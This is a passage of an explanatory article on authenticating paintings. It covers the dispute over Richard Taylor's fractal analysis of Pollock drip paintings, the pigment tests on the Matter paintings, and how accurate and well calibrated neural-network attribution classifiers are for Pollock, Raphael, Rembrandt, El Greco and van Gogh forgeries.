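If the points lie on a straight line, its steepness is the fractal dimension, D. Halving the box size doubles the count for a simple line, so D is 1, and quadruples it for a solid area, so D is 2. If the count triples, D is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.58, and the pattern falls between a line and a solid area. The papers in this dispute write the relation as N ∝ L^D, though strictly the exponent should be −D, because the count rises as the boxes shrink.

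Taylor's group found that the plots for Pollock's paintings had two straight stretches, one for small boxes and one for large ones. Taylor linked the larger patterns to the way Pollock moved, calling them "a fingerprint of the artist's body motion" in KSL's *Computer casts doubt on load of old Pollocks*. Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss (2007), in *Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis*, a critical study, list the group's published criteria for a Pollock:

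- The dimension for small boxes, D_D, is lower than the dimension for large boxes, D_L.
- The transition between the two is at a box size of more than 1 cm.
- The points lie close to the fitted lines, with a noise figure below 0.026.
- In a painting with several colours, each colour layer and the complete picture meet all three conditions.

### Taylor's test on 65 paintings

Taylor's group reported testing these criteria on paintings already known to be by Pollock or by someone else. According to the University of Oregon's *The facts about Pollock's fractals*, a timeline on Taylor's website, the analysis separated 14 authentic Pollocks from 51 other paintings with 100% accuracy.

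Scientific American's *Pollock or Not?* explains that students had painted 37 of the 51 paintings, while the other 14 were of unknown origin. This weakens the result, because nobody could say for certain that the analysis had classified those 14 correctly.

The perfect score on the Pollocks is also less impressive if, as the critics say, Taylor's group developed the criteria from its own set of Pollocks. Anyone who measures 14 people and then sets height limits to include them all will find all 14 within the limits. A fair test would have used only Pollocks that the group hadn't relied on to develop the criteria.

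The 37 student paintings were a better test, but they do not show how well the method would detect a skilled forger's work. Even for student work, 37 correct rejections leave some room for error, because a method that wrongly passed 8% of such paintings would still reject all 37 about one time in twenty.

### The drawing of stars

Katherine Jones-Smith, then a graduate student in astrophysics, tried box counting in 2004 while preparing a talk on Taylor's work. According to Science News' *Fractal or Fake?*, she wanted to check that not every scribble would count as a fractal, but to her surprise, her own did. After reading about the Matter paintings in 2006, she and the physicist Harsh Mathur published their objections in *Nature*.

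In *Revisiting Pollock's Drip Paintings*, Jones-Smith and Mathur (2006) analyzed *Untitled 5*, a crude freehand drawing of stars made on a computer. Its plot had slopes of 1.53 and 1.84 and a noise figure of 0.022, so it met all the criteria that Taylor's group had made public by then. Mathur's comments to Science News implied that Taylor was wrong.

They also argued that a canvas is too small to show whether a pattern is fractal. A Pollock is at most about a thousand times as wide as its smallest feature. The criteria split that range in two, so each slope depends on box sizes that differ by a factor of less than 100. Many patterns give a nearly straight line over such a short range. A simulated random walk of 100 steps, for example, gave a dimension of 1.35, although the true value for a very long random walk is 2.

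The fourth criterion raised a further problem, because two overlapping fractals do not generally make another fractal. Jones-Smith and Mathur showed this with two simple patterns. The first divides a bar into nine equal parts, keeps the first, third, seventh and ninth, and repeats this on each part kept. The number of pieces quadruples at each step, from 4 to 16 to 64. The second pattern keeps only the first, fifth and ninth parts, so its count triples, from 3 to 9 to 27. The two patterns share 2, 4 and then 8 pieces, so together they fill 5, 21 and then 83 boxes. Starting from the single bar, that total grows by a factor of 5, then 4.2, then about 3.95. Because this factor changes, the plot is not a straight line.

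Taylor's group replied in *Nature* that the layers of a Pollock overlap in a more complicated way, and that all of them could be fractal. The group also said that the critics' standard for the range of box sizes would rule out half the published research on physical fractals. Jones-Smith agreed that it would and said she was comfortable with that. Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician who coined the word "fractal", sided with Taylor and told *Science News* that he believed Pollocks were fractal.

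The mathematician Michael Barnsley pointed out to Science News that Taylor had a repeatable way to get numbers from a painting, and that these could be useful evidence of authorship whether or not the pattern was truly fractal. The numbers are useful only if Pollock's paintings give different results from other people's.

### Two imitations and three Pollocks

Jones-Smith, Mathur and the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss therefore tested real drip paintings. They commissioned two local artists, Alexandra Ash and Michael Hallen, who studied Pollock's technique and made nine pictures. The researchers analysed two of these, along with three undisputed Pollocks and two of the Matter paintings. For some paintings they also tried force-fitting, a more lenient procedure from Taylor's group. It requires the fitted transition to be above 1 cm, so a painting fitted this way automatically meets the second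 criterion.

| Painting | Painter | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free Form* (1946) | Pollock | Passes only with force-fitting | Transition below 1 cm in the complete picture |
| *Untitled* (about 1950) | Pollock | Fails | D_D is higher than D_L |
| *The Wooden Horse* (1948) | Pollock | Fails | D_D is higher than D_L in two colours |
| *Untitled 1* | Disputed (Matter) | Passes only with force-fitting | Transition below 1 cm in the complete picture |
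| *Untitled 14* | Disputed (Matter) | Fails | D_D is higher than D_L in two colours |
| *Number 8, 2007* | Ash and Hallen | Passes | Meets all the criteria |
| *Composition with Red and Black* | Ash and Hallen | Passes | Meets all the criteria |

The imitations did better than the Pollocks. Seven paintings are too few to give a useful error rate, and the researchers chose the two imitations because their colours were relatively easy to separate. But if the measurements are right, a single Pollock that fails the criteria disproves the claim that all his drip paintings meet them, and a single imitation that meets them disproves the claim that nobody else's do.

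The result for *Untitled 1* also conflicts with Taylor's finding that none of the six Matter paintings he analysed fitted. According to Scientific American, he had studied both of the Matter paintings in the table.

### Taylor's replies

Taylor said the critics had not reproduced his method. His group analyzed the star drawing and found that it was not fractal. USA Today (2006) reported the group's complaint that Jones-Smith and Mathur had used the technique improperly.

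Micolich, Scannell, Taylor and colleagues replied to the critics in *Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"* (2007). They pointed out that some of the fractal dimensions the critics had calculated were greater than 2. A flat picture cannot have a fractal dimension above 2, so they concluded that the critics' program contained a serious error.

This objection is easy to check with a small example. A completely painted square 100 pixels wide holds 100 boxes that are 10 pixels wide, but only nine whole boxes that are 30 pixels wide, because three fit along each side with a strip left over. These two counts give a dimension of log(100 ÷ 9) ÷ log 3, or about 2.19, although the true dimension is exactly 2. Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss (2008) made the same point with a filled canvas and several standard fractals in *Reply to Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"*. A measured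 dimension slightly above 2 can be an ordinary measurement error, so it does not prove that the program was faulty.

Taylor's objections to the results for individual Pollocks are harder to judge. He told Scientific American that the critics had applied his criteria incorrectly to *Untitled*, and that their result for *The Wooden Horse* depended on paint covering less than 5% of the canvas. The second point is fair, since by the critics' own figures the orange and yellow layers that failed covered only about 3% of the canvas together. *Untitled* is stronger evidence against the criteria. It has a single layer of black enamel on paper, so there was little risk of confusing colours, and its two fractal dimensions were clearly in the wrong order, at about 1.73 and 1.36.

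Colour separation was the most serious obstacle to repeating Taylor's work. In a digital photograph, shades that people see as red and black can have overlapping colour values, so somebody has to decide which pixels belong to which layer. Jones-Smith and colleagues used two procedures and reported that the results agreed well. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who had worked on art authentication, still thought their approach was fairly simple and said it could have skewed the results. But Jones-Smith and colleagues complained that Taylor's group had never published enough about its own colour separation for them to calibrate their method against it.

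They also complained that Taylor's group had not published a table of the paintings it had analysed and their measurements, and had ignored requests for the basic figures. The number of Pollocks in the analysis fell from 20 in a 2002 article to 17 in a draft of the later paper and 14 in the published version. *Free Form* was on the draft's list but not the final one. There may be an innocent explanation, but outsiders could not repeat the analysis or find out why paintings had disappeared from it.

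Both groups also had links to the art experts in the dispute. Taylor was working for the Foundation, and O'Connor doubted the paintings' authenticity. The critics worked at the same university as Landau and, in their 2007 paper, thanked her for discussions. These links are another reason to want data that others could check, though they do not make either analysis wrong.

Taylor's final defence was that he had never offered a complete test of authenticity. Micolich and colleagues wrote that the presence or absence of his fractal patterns proved nothing alone, and was only one clue alongside provenance, connoisseurship and materials. Taylor had given the same warning when the Foundation released his results, but some of his earlier statements went further. Jones-Smith and colleagues quote a 2003 chapter in which he wrote that "a fractal analysis can be used to authenticate a drip painting".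 Even to serve as a clue, the patterns would have to be more common in genuine works than in imitations, and the critics disputed that they were.

### What the paint showed

While the physicists argued, conservation scientists at the Harvard University Art Museums were testing the paint on three of the Matter paintings. They reported in January 2007 that all three contained materials probably not available until after Pollock's death. One had a brown pigment first sold in 1986, according to ArtsJournal's *The matter of the Matter “Pollocks” gets curiouser and curiouser* (2007). Another had an orange pigment not available until 1971, and the third had a paint medium that probably dated from 1962 or 1963 at the earliest.

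The Harvard team concluded that later restoration could explain a clear coating and some adhesives on one painting, but not its very modern pigments, which were in areas that no restorer had treated.

Radiocarbon dating gave a less decisive result. Atmospheric nuclear tests raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air from the mid-1950s, and plants that grew afterwards absorbed some of it. Khandekar, Mancusi-Ungaro and colleagues (2010) found no such "bomb" carbon in the full Harvard study, *A Technical Analysis of Three Paintings Attributed to Jackson Pollock*. The New York Sun had explained that the test was on the cardboard supports. The cardboard could therefore have dated from the 1940s, but somebody could have painted on it decades later, as van Meegeren painted on old canvases. The result left an early date possible without weakening the evidence from the paint.

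Two other groups examined more of the paintings. *Pollocks*, a blog post from September 2007, summarises their findings from the catalogue of an exhibition at Boston College. Orion Analytical, a private laboratory in Massachusetts, examined 23 paintings, including the three from the Harvard study, and found materials patented after Pollock's death in 16 of them. Scientists at Boston's Museum of Fine Arts examined nine. Their findings agreed with Orion's on the six paintings that both groups examined, and one of the other three contained a red pigment patented in 1983. Altogether, 17 of the 26 paintings studied contained materials patented after Pollock's death.

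Landau and the art historian Claude Cernuschi, who worked with her on the exhibition, argued that reference books on patents might be wrong or incomplete. They also suggested that the paints could have been experimental or custom-made, from a Swiss art supplies shop owned by Herbert Matter's brother-in-law. A pigment can be made before it is patented, so such explanations might account for one surprising result, but they are poor explanations for several unrelated pigments and paint media, some of them decades too late, in 17 pictures.

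The Museum of Fine Arts scientists, Richard Newman and Michele Derrick, were more cautious about the group as a whole. According to a summary of their essay in the comments on The Arts Fuse's *Anonymous Sources*, they thought Pollock could have painted the pictures that contained no late materials, and could have started some of those that had them only in the upper layers. The journalist Greg Cook replied there that whenever the museum's own tests had found late materials, they were in the earliest layers, which would mean that those paintings were begun after Pollock died.

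That leaves nine paintings with no detected materials from after 1956. As with the old masters, materials from the right period show only that an attribution is possible. The main evidence that Pollock painted these nine was the wrapping and their discovery with the others. If at least 17 of the wrapped pictures were not by Pollock, the wrapping is weak evidence for the rest.

### A correct verdict from an unproven method

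Taylor wrote that the pigment studies "supported our conclusions". They supported his conclusion about the paintings, which probably were not Pollock's, but they did not show that his test was reliable. A program that rejected every painting would also have been right about these, as it would have been about the Beltracchi forgeries.

The six rejections are still some evidence about the test, because tossing a coin for each painting would reject all six only one time in 64. But a test that rejects nearly everything would usually reject all six too, and the critics had found that two of three undisputed Pollocks failed.

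Two hypothetical tests show why those failures matter. The first rejects 95% of imitations and 5% of genuine Pollocks. An imitation is therefore 19 times as likely to be rejected as a genuine Pollock, so a rejection is strong evidence against a painting's authenticity. The second test rejects 95% of both, so its rejections provide no evidence. If the Matter paintings were all imitations, both tests would probably reject all six, and the later pigment results would seem to confirm both tests equally.

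The pigment results also do not count against the critics, who had not said that the Matter paintings were genuine. Their position, as Mathur put it to Scientific American, was that fractal analysis "doesn't allow you to have a position", which is compatible with the discovery of late pigments. The pigment evidence was better than the fractal evidence because three groups had examined overlapping sets of paintings, and other chemists could understand and repeat their tests.

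Later studies suggest that fractal measurements may still be useful in combination with others. Irfan and Stork (2009) wrote that no single feature of this kind was likely to be highly reliable for a task as complex as authenticating Pollocks. In *What makes a Pollock Pollock* (2015), the computer scientist Lior Shamir used 4,024 measurements of each image, and his program distinguished Pollocks from imitations in 93% of cases. According to Taylor's timeline, the fractal measurements contributed most to this accuracy. Taylor's group has since trained a neural network on Pollock's patterns. None of this validates the original criteria, since a measurement can improve a larger system without being a good test alone.

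### What each side conceded

Taylor eventually accepted some of the criticism. In his timeline, he concedes that Jones-Smith raised one valid issue, whether Pollock's patterns cover a wide enough range of sizes to count as fractal. He also calls the critics' second study a "useful warning" that the method's success depends on the quality of the images and how researchers process them. But he still maintains that Pollock's paintings are fractal and that fractal analysis can help identify them.

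The critics conceded less. Jones-Smith agreed that her standard would disqualify more than half of the published work on physical fractals, and she later called Taylor's research "well-motivated". But after *Physical Review E* accepted the study of the commissioned imitations, she said the study "closes the question" of whether fractal analysis can authenticate these paintings, according to Science News' *Never mind the Pollock ‘fractals’*.

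Landau, an art historian, called fractal analysis a "very new and contested field" in 2006, and she stood by the attribution after the pigment results came out. According to the NZ Herald, the Harvard scientists stopped short of calling the works fakes. Newman and Derrick acknowledged that materials alone cannot prove who made a painting.

The Foundation praised Taylor's "valuable contribution" in February 2006 but said it would wait for more research before giving a final opinion. The Foundation still had not made an official decision when Science News reported on the dispute a year later, after the Harvard results. Boston College went ahead with its exhibition in September 2007. The museum's director, Nancy Netzer, said the exhibition's subject was "the state of the question", not the authenticity of the paintings.

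## Accuracy tests of neural networks that attribute paintings

In 2024 Taylor's group published a neural network that separated Pollock's poured paintings from other artists' work with 98.9% accuracy. Taylor's earlier fractal test used criteria that people could read and dispute, whereas the network learned its own from examples. Other groups have built similar networks for Raphael, van Gogh and Rembrandt, and *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (Afifi, Kalimullin and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained for Rubens. Researchers can test such a network on hundreds of paintings whose makers are already established, so its accuracy is easier to measure than that of the laboratories in the famous disputes.

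### How an attribution classifier works

Researchers begin with photographs of works that experts accept as the artist's, and of contrast works by other people. Taylor's group used 189 Pollocks and 399 contrast works in *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock poured paintings* (Smith, Holt and colleagues, 2024). Of the contrast works, 284 were also poured paintings, including deliberate imitations, commercial pictures and children's work. The other 115 were abstract works in other techniques by artists such as Klee and Kandinsky.

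A few hundred pictures is a small training set for a neural network, so the group cut each photograph into overlapping sets of square tiles. The smallest tiles covered 10 cm of canvas, and the size rose in steps of 5 cm to the largest square that would fit. Pollock's *Blue Poles*, which is almost five metres wide, produced 2,387 tiles, and the whole collection about 247,500.

For each tile, the network calculates a number between 0 (unlike Pollock) and 1 (like Pollock). During training, a program compares that number with the correct label, slightly adjusts the network's settings to reduce the error, then moves on to more tiles. The group started with ResNet50, a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs, and retrained it on the paintings. This method, called transfer learning, reduces the number of new examples needed. But such a network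 has millions of adjustable settings, and *Painting authentication using CNNs and sliding window feature extraction* warns that it can easily overfit a small collection, meaning that it fits peculiarities of the training pictures that do not carry over to new ones.

To detect overfitting, researchers test the network on paintings left out of training. All the tiles from one painting must be in either the training set or the test set, because a network trained on part of a canvas might recognise the neighbouring part. Smith and colleagues followed this rule.

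The last step is to turn the tile results into one score for the painting. Suppose 90 small tiles average 0.2 and 10 large tiles average 0.8. Counting every tile equally gives 0.26, but averaging the tiles of each size first and then averaging those two results gives 0.5. Smith and colleagues tried both methods and chose the second because it was more accurate. They then set a threshold of 0.56, and the program classified any picture with that score or higher as a Pollock.

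### Early results for Pollock and Raphael

The group tested the Pollock network on 47 Pollocks and 95 other works that it had not used for training. The network classified all the Pollocks correctly but misclassified two of the other works as Pollocks. One was by Henri Michaux, and the other was made with the "Pollockizer", a swinging paint container that Taylor's group uses to make imitations. Two errors in 142 works would give an accuracy of 98.6%, so the reported 98.9% probably also counts second photographs of some Pollocks.

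The 98.9% figure is a best case. The group chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test pictures themselves. *Water Birds*, the lowest-scoring Pollock among them, scored exactly 0.56, while a picture Taylor painted scored 0.55. The group also tried several random selections for the larger part of the test set and kept the one with the best results. It had reserved 37 works for a final check but included them when setting the threshold. Few pictures scored near the middle of the scale, so a somewhat different threshold would not have changed the accuracy much.

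In 2023, a group led by the computer scientist Hassan Ugail, working with the imaging scientist David Stork, published a neural network for identifying Raphael's paintings. It used 49 accepted Raphaels and 49 works by other painters, and Navigating.art gives its accuracy as 98%. The researchers tested it on a fifth of their images. A fifth of 98 paintings is about 20, and one mistake among 20 would lower the accuracy to 95%, so the 98% cannot be the share of test paintings it classified correctly.

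The explanation may be that the group had enlarged its collection with rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures. According to its outline of the procedure, the group made these copies before dividing the images into training and test sets. If so, versions of the same painting could have been in both sets, which would inflate the accuracy. But the researchers write elsewhere that they altered only the training images, so it is unclear whether this happened.

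The group also found that the network sometimes failed to distinguish imitations from Raphaels, and added a separate measurement of the edges of brushstrokes. One of the researchers painted an imitation of a Raphael self-portrait, and the system gave it a 0.32 probability of being a Raphael, which counted as a rejection. The test was useful because the painter was known for certain, but it covered only one picture.

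### The 2026 Rembrandt study

Arias–Rosales and colleagues published a larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. Their system combines a neural network with guidance from an expert curator. They collected photographs from 102 museums and collections, according to Pace.

The contrast works were more relevant than those in the Raphael study, because a pupil is often the alternative when scholars doubt a Rembrandt. Múlt-kor's *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (2026) reports that they included 158 paintings by Rembrandt's pupils and 223 by his teachers and contemporaries. Others were by artists who had influenced Rembrandt, or whose style had looked similar to his in earlier computer analyses.

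The system was right about 91.5% of the time. A program that answered "not Rembrandt" every time would be right for 1,014 of the collection's 1,325 pictures, or 76.5%. Arias–Rosales and colleagues also report that the system's recall, the share of Rembrandts it recognised, was as high as 97.9%. Recall does not measure how many other painters' works a system accepts, so a program that accepted everything would have a recall of 100%.

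The system's accuracy rose to 95.8% on high-confidence attributions. It is a good sign that accuracy rises with confidence, but the usefulness to a museum depends on which paintings receive high-confidence attributions. A disputed workshop painting may well not be among them.

Telling members of Rembrandt's circle apart is harder. Colizzi, Soares da Costa Filho and Lorusso (2026), in *Attribution and Evaluation of Works of Art*, compared several programs on 1,578 images relating to 16 painters of his school. The best program was right about 72% of the time, compared with about 6% for picking one of the 16 names at random.

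### Comparing brushwork without labelled examples

The Rembrandt network needs examples of each category, but for many workshop paintings, such as El Greco's *The Baptism of Christ*, there are no examples of the assistants' work. El Greco still had the picture when he died in 1614, and the Toledo hospital that had commissioned it didn't receive it until almost ten years later. Art historians have suggested that his son, Jorge Manuel, and other members of the workshop finished it.

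In *PATCH*, Van Horn, Smith and colleagues (2026) developed a method that compares two areas of paint without knowing who painted either. They scan the relief of the surface, including the tiny ridges left by the brush, and divide each area into squares 1 cm wide. They then train a network to tell which area each square came from. If different people painted the two areas, the network should be able to sort squares it was not trained on. If one person painted both with the same materials, it should do no better than chance.

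The researchers repeat the training 26 times for each pair of areas and compare the results with those expected from coin tossing. They then link the areas the network could not tell apart, and another program sorts the linked areas into groups.

They tested the method on 25 small paintings by nine students, who had all painted the same photograph of lilies with the same kinds of brushes and paint. There are 300 ways to pair the 25 paintings, and in 23 of those pairs both paintings were by the same student. A program that called every pair "different" would be right 92% of the time, so plain accuracy would be a poor measure. The study instead reports F1 scores, which take account of both missed pairs and false matches:

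F1 = 2 × correct pairs of one kind ÷ (2 × correct pairs of that kind + all errors)

The F1 score was 0.889 for pairs by the same student and 0.991 for pairs by different students. Only one set of whole numbers fits both scores. The method must have identified 20 of the 23 same-student pairs and 275 of the 277 different-student pairs, making five errors:

- same student: 40 ÷ (40 + 5) = 0.889
- different students: 550 ÷ (550 + 5) = 0.991

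The grouping step then correctly sorted the 25 paintings into nine groups, one for each student. The researchers knew for certain who had painted each picture, but they had developed the method on the same 25 paintings. In Scientific American's *Did AI just solve the mystery of one of El Greco’s most enigmatic paintings?*, Mark Hamilton, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said he would be cautious about any result for old paintings until the researchers had validated the system on some.

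The researchers also applied the method to El Greco's *Christ on the Cross*, which art historians attribute to him alone, and found one consistent way of working. In *The Baptism*, the method linked areas that scholars had assigned to different painters. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve researchers using AI at hair-width scale to reveal Renaissance* (2026), this suggests a single set of materials, or even a single painter.

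The method treats the network's failure to tell two areas apart as evidence that one person painted both. That inference works for *The Baptism* only if the network could have told El Greco's work from that of his son, Jorge Manuel. The test on students' paintings doesn't establish this, because the students chose their own styles, while Jorge Manuel worked in his father's workshop. Taylor, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that students' work may vary more than that of artists from one workshop, and that the analysis could not settle the question either way. A better test would use areas that documents securely attribute to El Greco and to Jorge Manuel, if enough survive.

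### From an accuracy figure to a probability

Accuracy is the share of a test collection that a program classifies correctly. Neither accuracy nor a painting's score gives the probability that the program is right about that painting. In two extreme examples from Smith and colleagues' results, a photograph of a thicket scored 0.71, well above the threshold for a Pollock, and some computer-generated fractals scored close to 1. The images resembled Pollock's work in the ways the network measures, but there was no chance that he had painted them.

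A score can serve as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. About 80% of the pictures that a well-calibrated system scores at 0.8 are genuine. Researchers can check this by grouping pictures with known answers by score and counting the genuine ones in each group. Navigating.art notes that neural networks can assign very high confidence to their answers and still be poorly calibrated. Smith and colleagues did not present their score as a probability and left calculating one to future research.

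Checking calibration takes a lot of pictures. Ten pictures that a perfectly calibrated system scores at 0.8 should include eight genuine ones on average, but six or ten would not be surprising. If only a few dozen of an artist's works survive, they may be too few to tell a well-calibrated system from a poorly calibrated one.

The probability also depends on how common genuine works are among the pictures that people submit. Kallir says that about 95% of the works submitted to her institute as Schieles are not his. Suppose she is right and a classifier examines 2,000 submissions, or about 20 years' worth. Then 100 are genuine and 1,900 are not. If the classifier is 85% accurate on both kinds, it accepts 85 of the genuine works and 285 of the others, so about 23% of its "genuine" verdicts (85 of 370) are right.

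At 98.9% accuracy, it accepts about 99 genuine works and 21 others, so a "genuine" verdict is right about 83% of the time. In general, if p is the share of submissions that are genuine and a is the accuracy on both kinds:

probability that a "genuine" verdict is right = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

Rejections are much more reliable. Even at 85% accuracy, about 99% of the "not genuine" verdicts are right, mainly because so few submissions are genuine. A program that rejected everything would classify about 95% of submissions correctly, more than the 85% classifier, but it would reject every genuine Schiele.

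The same problem affects a calibrated score. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on a collection in which half the works are genuine, and it gives a new picture a score of 85.7%, the figure reported for the Badminton Lute Player. That score means odds of 6 to 1 that the picture is genuine. If the picture instead comes from a group in which only 5% are genuine, the odds before the test are 1 to 19. Multiplying the two odds gives 6 to 19, or a probability of 24%.

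Neither calculation is an estimate for any real painting. Before it is scored, a picture with good documents and suitable materials is much more likely to be authentic than an average submission, so it would also be more likely to be authentic after receiving the same score.

### When the labels come from the experts

Owners sometimes turn to a neural network because they disagree with the experts, but the network learned from pictures that experts labelled. A test that also relies on experts' labels will count the network as wrong whenever it corrects an expert's mistake.

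Suppose 15 of the 311 accepted Rembrandts were really by pupils. A perfect program would reject those 15 and score 98.9%, while a program that repeated all the experts' mistakes would score 100%.

Training labels can also influence later verdicts. Smith and colleagues included eight of the Matter paintings in the training set as examples of work not by Pollock. They had good reason to, given the pigment results, but if the network now rejected other paintings from the same find, that would not be independent evidence against those paintings.

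One reply is that a network can learn an artist's usual manner if most of the labels are right, and might then flag the wrongly labelled pictures as unusual. Boccuzzo, Meyer and Schaerf (2024) tried this with the forger Beltracchi in *Art Forgery Detection using Kolmogorov Arnold and Convolutional Neural Networks*. They note that only 14 of his roughly 300 forgeries had been identified, so some of the others could be among the accepted works in their training data.

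Researchers trained a network to recognise Beltracchi and 11 artists whose work he had forged, using 1,334 paintings. They repeated the training with ten different splits of the paintings, so that every accepted work was in a test set at least once. Each time, the network classified between 13 and 21 accepted paintings as Beltracchi's, which the researchers describe as roughly 1% of the data. They found this encouraging because a few wrong labels should have little effect on the network.

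But the 1% is not an estimate of how many forgeries the collection contains. If the training set included several undiscovered Beltracchi forgeries labelled as genuine works by Max Ernst, the network could have learned to accept others like them. The flagged paintings may also be unusual works by the artists they are attributed to. Someone would have to examine the paintings' documents and materials to find out.

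A more convincing reply is to use labels that do not depend on connoisseurs. The student paintings in the El Greco study are one example. Taylor's group also watched 32 adults and 18 children pour paint at events it organised, so it knew that none of their pictures was a Pollock. The network gave these pictures average scores below 0.01. But such labels are easiest to get for modern imitations and are rarely available for seventeenth-century portraits.

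### Missing imitators and tests on known forgeries

A network learns to distinguish an artist's paintings from the contrast works its makers chose. In the Raphael study, these included pictures by Rembrandt, van Dyck and Peter Lely, all born more than 75 years after Raphael died. The researchers looked for painters with some resemblance to Raphael, but the owner of a disputed Raphael more likely needs to rule out one of Raphael's assistants or a later copyist.

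*Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics*, a 2017 review, notes that even laypeople can find it easy to identify an artist among others with different styles, whereas experts can struggle to see how a forgery differs from the original. A program that is good at telling such artists apart may therefore be poor at detecting forgeries.

The error rate can depend heavily on which contrast works are chosen. After the Pollock network wrongly accepted a picture by Henri Michaux, Smith and colleagues tested nine more of his pictures, and it accepted two of them. The error rate was 2 in 95 for the contrast works in the main test but 3 in 10 for Michaux, although he was not trying to pass his work off as Pollock's.

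In *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries*, Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on actual forgeries. Two of the researchers worked for Art Recognition. Their collection had 126 genuine van Goghs, 212 pictures by similar painters and 19 forgeries and imitations. Of those 19, 11 came from the Wacker case and eight were by John Myatt, a former forger who now sells acknowledged fakes.

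When the training set included some of the forgeries, the better of their two networks detected 71% of those it had not seen. When it was trained only on genuine van Goghs and pictures by similar painters, it detected 27%. It accepted 96% of the genuine van Goghs in both cases, so testing it only on van Gogh's own work would not have revealed the difference.

The researchers then used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, to make 30 pictures in van Gogh's style, and added them to the contrast set as a substitute for the missing forgeries. Detection rose from 27% to 66% without human forgeries in training, and from 71% to 87% with them.

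The table uses Kallir's 95% to show what these results would mean for an owner. It assumes that 5% of submissions are genuine and that the false ones are as hard to classify as the pictures in each test.

| Network and contrast works used in training | Genuine works accepted | False works accepted | Chance that a "genuine" verdict is right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pollock: various other works and imitations | 100% | 2% | 71% |
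| Van Gogh: similar painters only | 96% | 73% | 6% |
| Van Gogh: similar painters and synthetic images | 94% | 34% | 13% |
| Van Gogh: similar painters and forgeries | 96% | 29% | 15% |
| Van Gogh: similar painters, forgeries and synthetic images | 96% | 13% | 27% |

A "genuine" verdict from the network trained only on similar painters would barely raise the probability above the original 5%. Real submissions probably include many crude fakes that are easier to detect, so the van Gogh figures understate accuracy for an average submission. They are more relevant to good forgeries, which are the most likely to get past an expert.

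The van Gogh percentages are also uncertain, because each test set contained only about three forgeries. The researchers repeated the test with ten random divisions of the pictures, but always used the same 19 forgeries. When they added synthetic images from a second kind of program to the best mixture, detection fell from 87% to 74%. The large improvement from 27% to 66% suggests that synthetic images help, but the exact figures are weaker evidence of how much.

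Even the 71% may overstate how well the network would do on a new forger's work. With only two forgers in the collection, a random division would nearly always put work by both into the training set. The test therefore mostly measured whether the network could recognise more work by forgers it had already learned from. Researchers could test it on an unfamiliar forger by training it on Wacker's pictures and testing it on Myatt's, and then doing the reverse.

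### Photography and restoration

A network might also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with the artist. If one museum photographed most of the genuine works, the network could learn to recognise that museum's lighting. It could also rely on file size, varnish or the effects of a restoration. Researchers call this shortcut learning. A network that relies on shortcuts can produce excellent results on test photographs from the same sources, but fail when an owner submits one from elsewhere. *Verification of historical sketches via one-class learning on compact feature representations* lists such a change of conditions, known as domain shift, among the main practical obstacles to computer attribution.

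In the Pollock study, Smith and colleagues scanned the Pollocks from art books and the catalogue raisonné, but downloaded the commercial poured paintings from the internet at much lower resolution. A network could have separated some of the pictures by image quality alone.

The group had both colour and lower-resolution black-and-white images of many Pollocks, and the average scores of the two sets differed by only 0.01. Turning the colour images grey lowered the average by 0.02. The Pollocks fell below the threshold only when the group cut the resolution about thirtyfold in each direction. Across all the test pictures, the score did not correlate with resolution. These results make it unlikely that the network relied on a simple shortcut based on colour or sharpness.

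The group also tried to work out what the network was measuring. A picture's score hardly correlated with its fractal dimension, the main measure in Taylor's earlier test. It correlated strongly with how consistent the results were across tile sizes, which the group interpreted as a sign of fractal patterns. Julian Smith, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the University of Oregon's *Artificial intelligence can spy art forgeries, UO study finds* that a network might succeed "for the wrong reasons", but said this one was doing what the group expected. However, the consistency measure comes from the network's own scores, so it is weaker evidence than an independent measurement of the paintings.

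The Rembrandt system produces heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced its decision. If the marked area is a damaged corner or the edge of the frame, a curator can see that something is wrong. A heatmap that marks a face is less informative, because the system might be responding to Rembrandt's brushwork or to a restorer's retouching, and the map would look much the same in either case.

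Scanning the surface, as in the El Greco study, avoids differences in lighting and colour but not the effects of damage. Van Horn and colleagues left out badly cracked areas and repeated the analysis with a different selection of areas. Local damage or repairs would also tend to make an area look different from the rest, so they are a poor explanation for the unexpected similarity in *The Baptism*. A treatment that flattened the paint across the whole canvas could explain it better, since it might remove the differences between two painters' brushwork.

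The most direct check of a network that uses photographs would be to test it on pictures of genuine works and imitations taken with the same camera and lighting. Museums that have kept forgeries of an artist's work could do this. The Wacker forgeries would be a good place to start, because the museums that hold them also own genuine van Goghs.

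## Neural network verdicts on disputed paintings, 2021 to 2026

The owner of a disputed painting has a single score for a single picture and, unlike researchers running accuracy tests, no agreed answer to compare it with. Most public disputes since 2021 have involved Art Recognition, the Swiss company behind the Caravaggio result. Harris (2025), in *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens's most famous works?*, reports that the company says it has completed more than 500 evaluations. Only a few have reached the newspapers, often because they contradicted someone's opinion of a painting.

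The company trains a separate network for each artist and had trained them for more than 200 artists by 2026, according to Holland. Its contrast works include forgeries, pupils' copies, followers' pictures and AI-generated imitations. Staff match them to the accepted works by subject, add flipped, rotated and relit versions of each photograph, and cut the images into patches. Training takes up to a week, and analysing a painting takes another day or two.

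These are nine of its best-documented results:

| Painting | Claimed artist | Art Recognition's result | Position of museums and specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Samson and Delilah*, London | Rubens | 91.78% against | National Gallery keeps the attribution |
| De Brécy Tondo | Raphael | 85% against | Disputed |
| *The Bath of Diana*, French private collection | Rubens | Partly by Rubens | Büttner rejects it |
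| *The Lute Player*, formerly at Badminton House | Caravaggio | 85.7% in favour | Christiansen and Sotheby's reject it |
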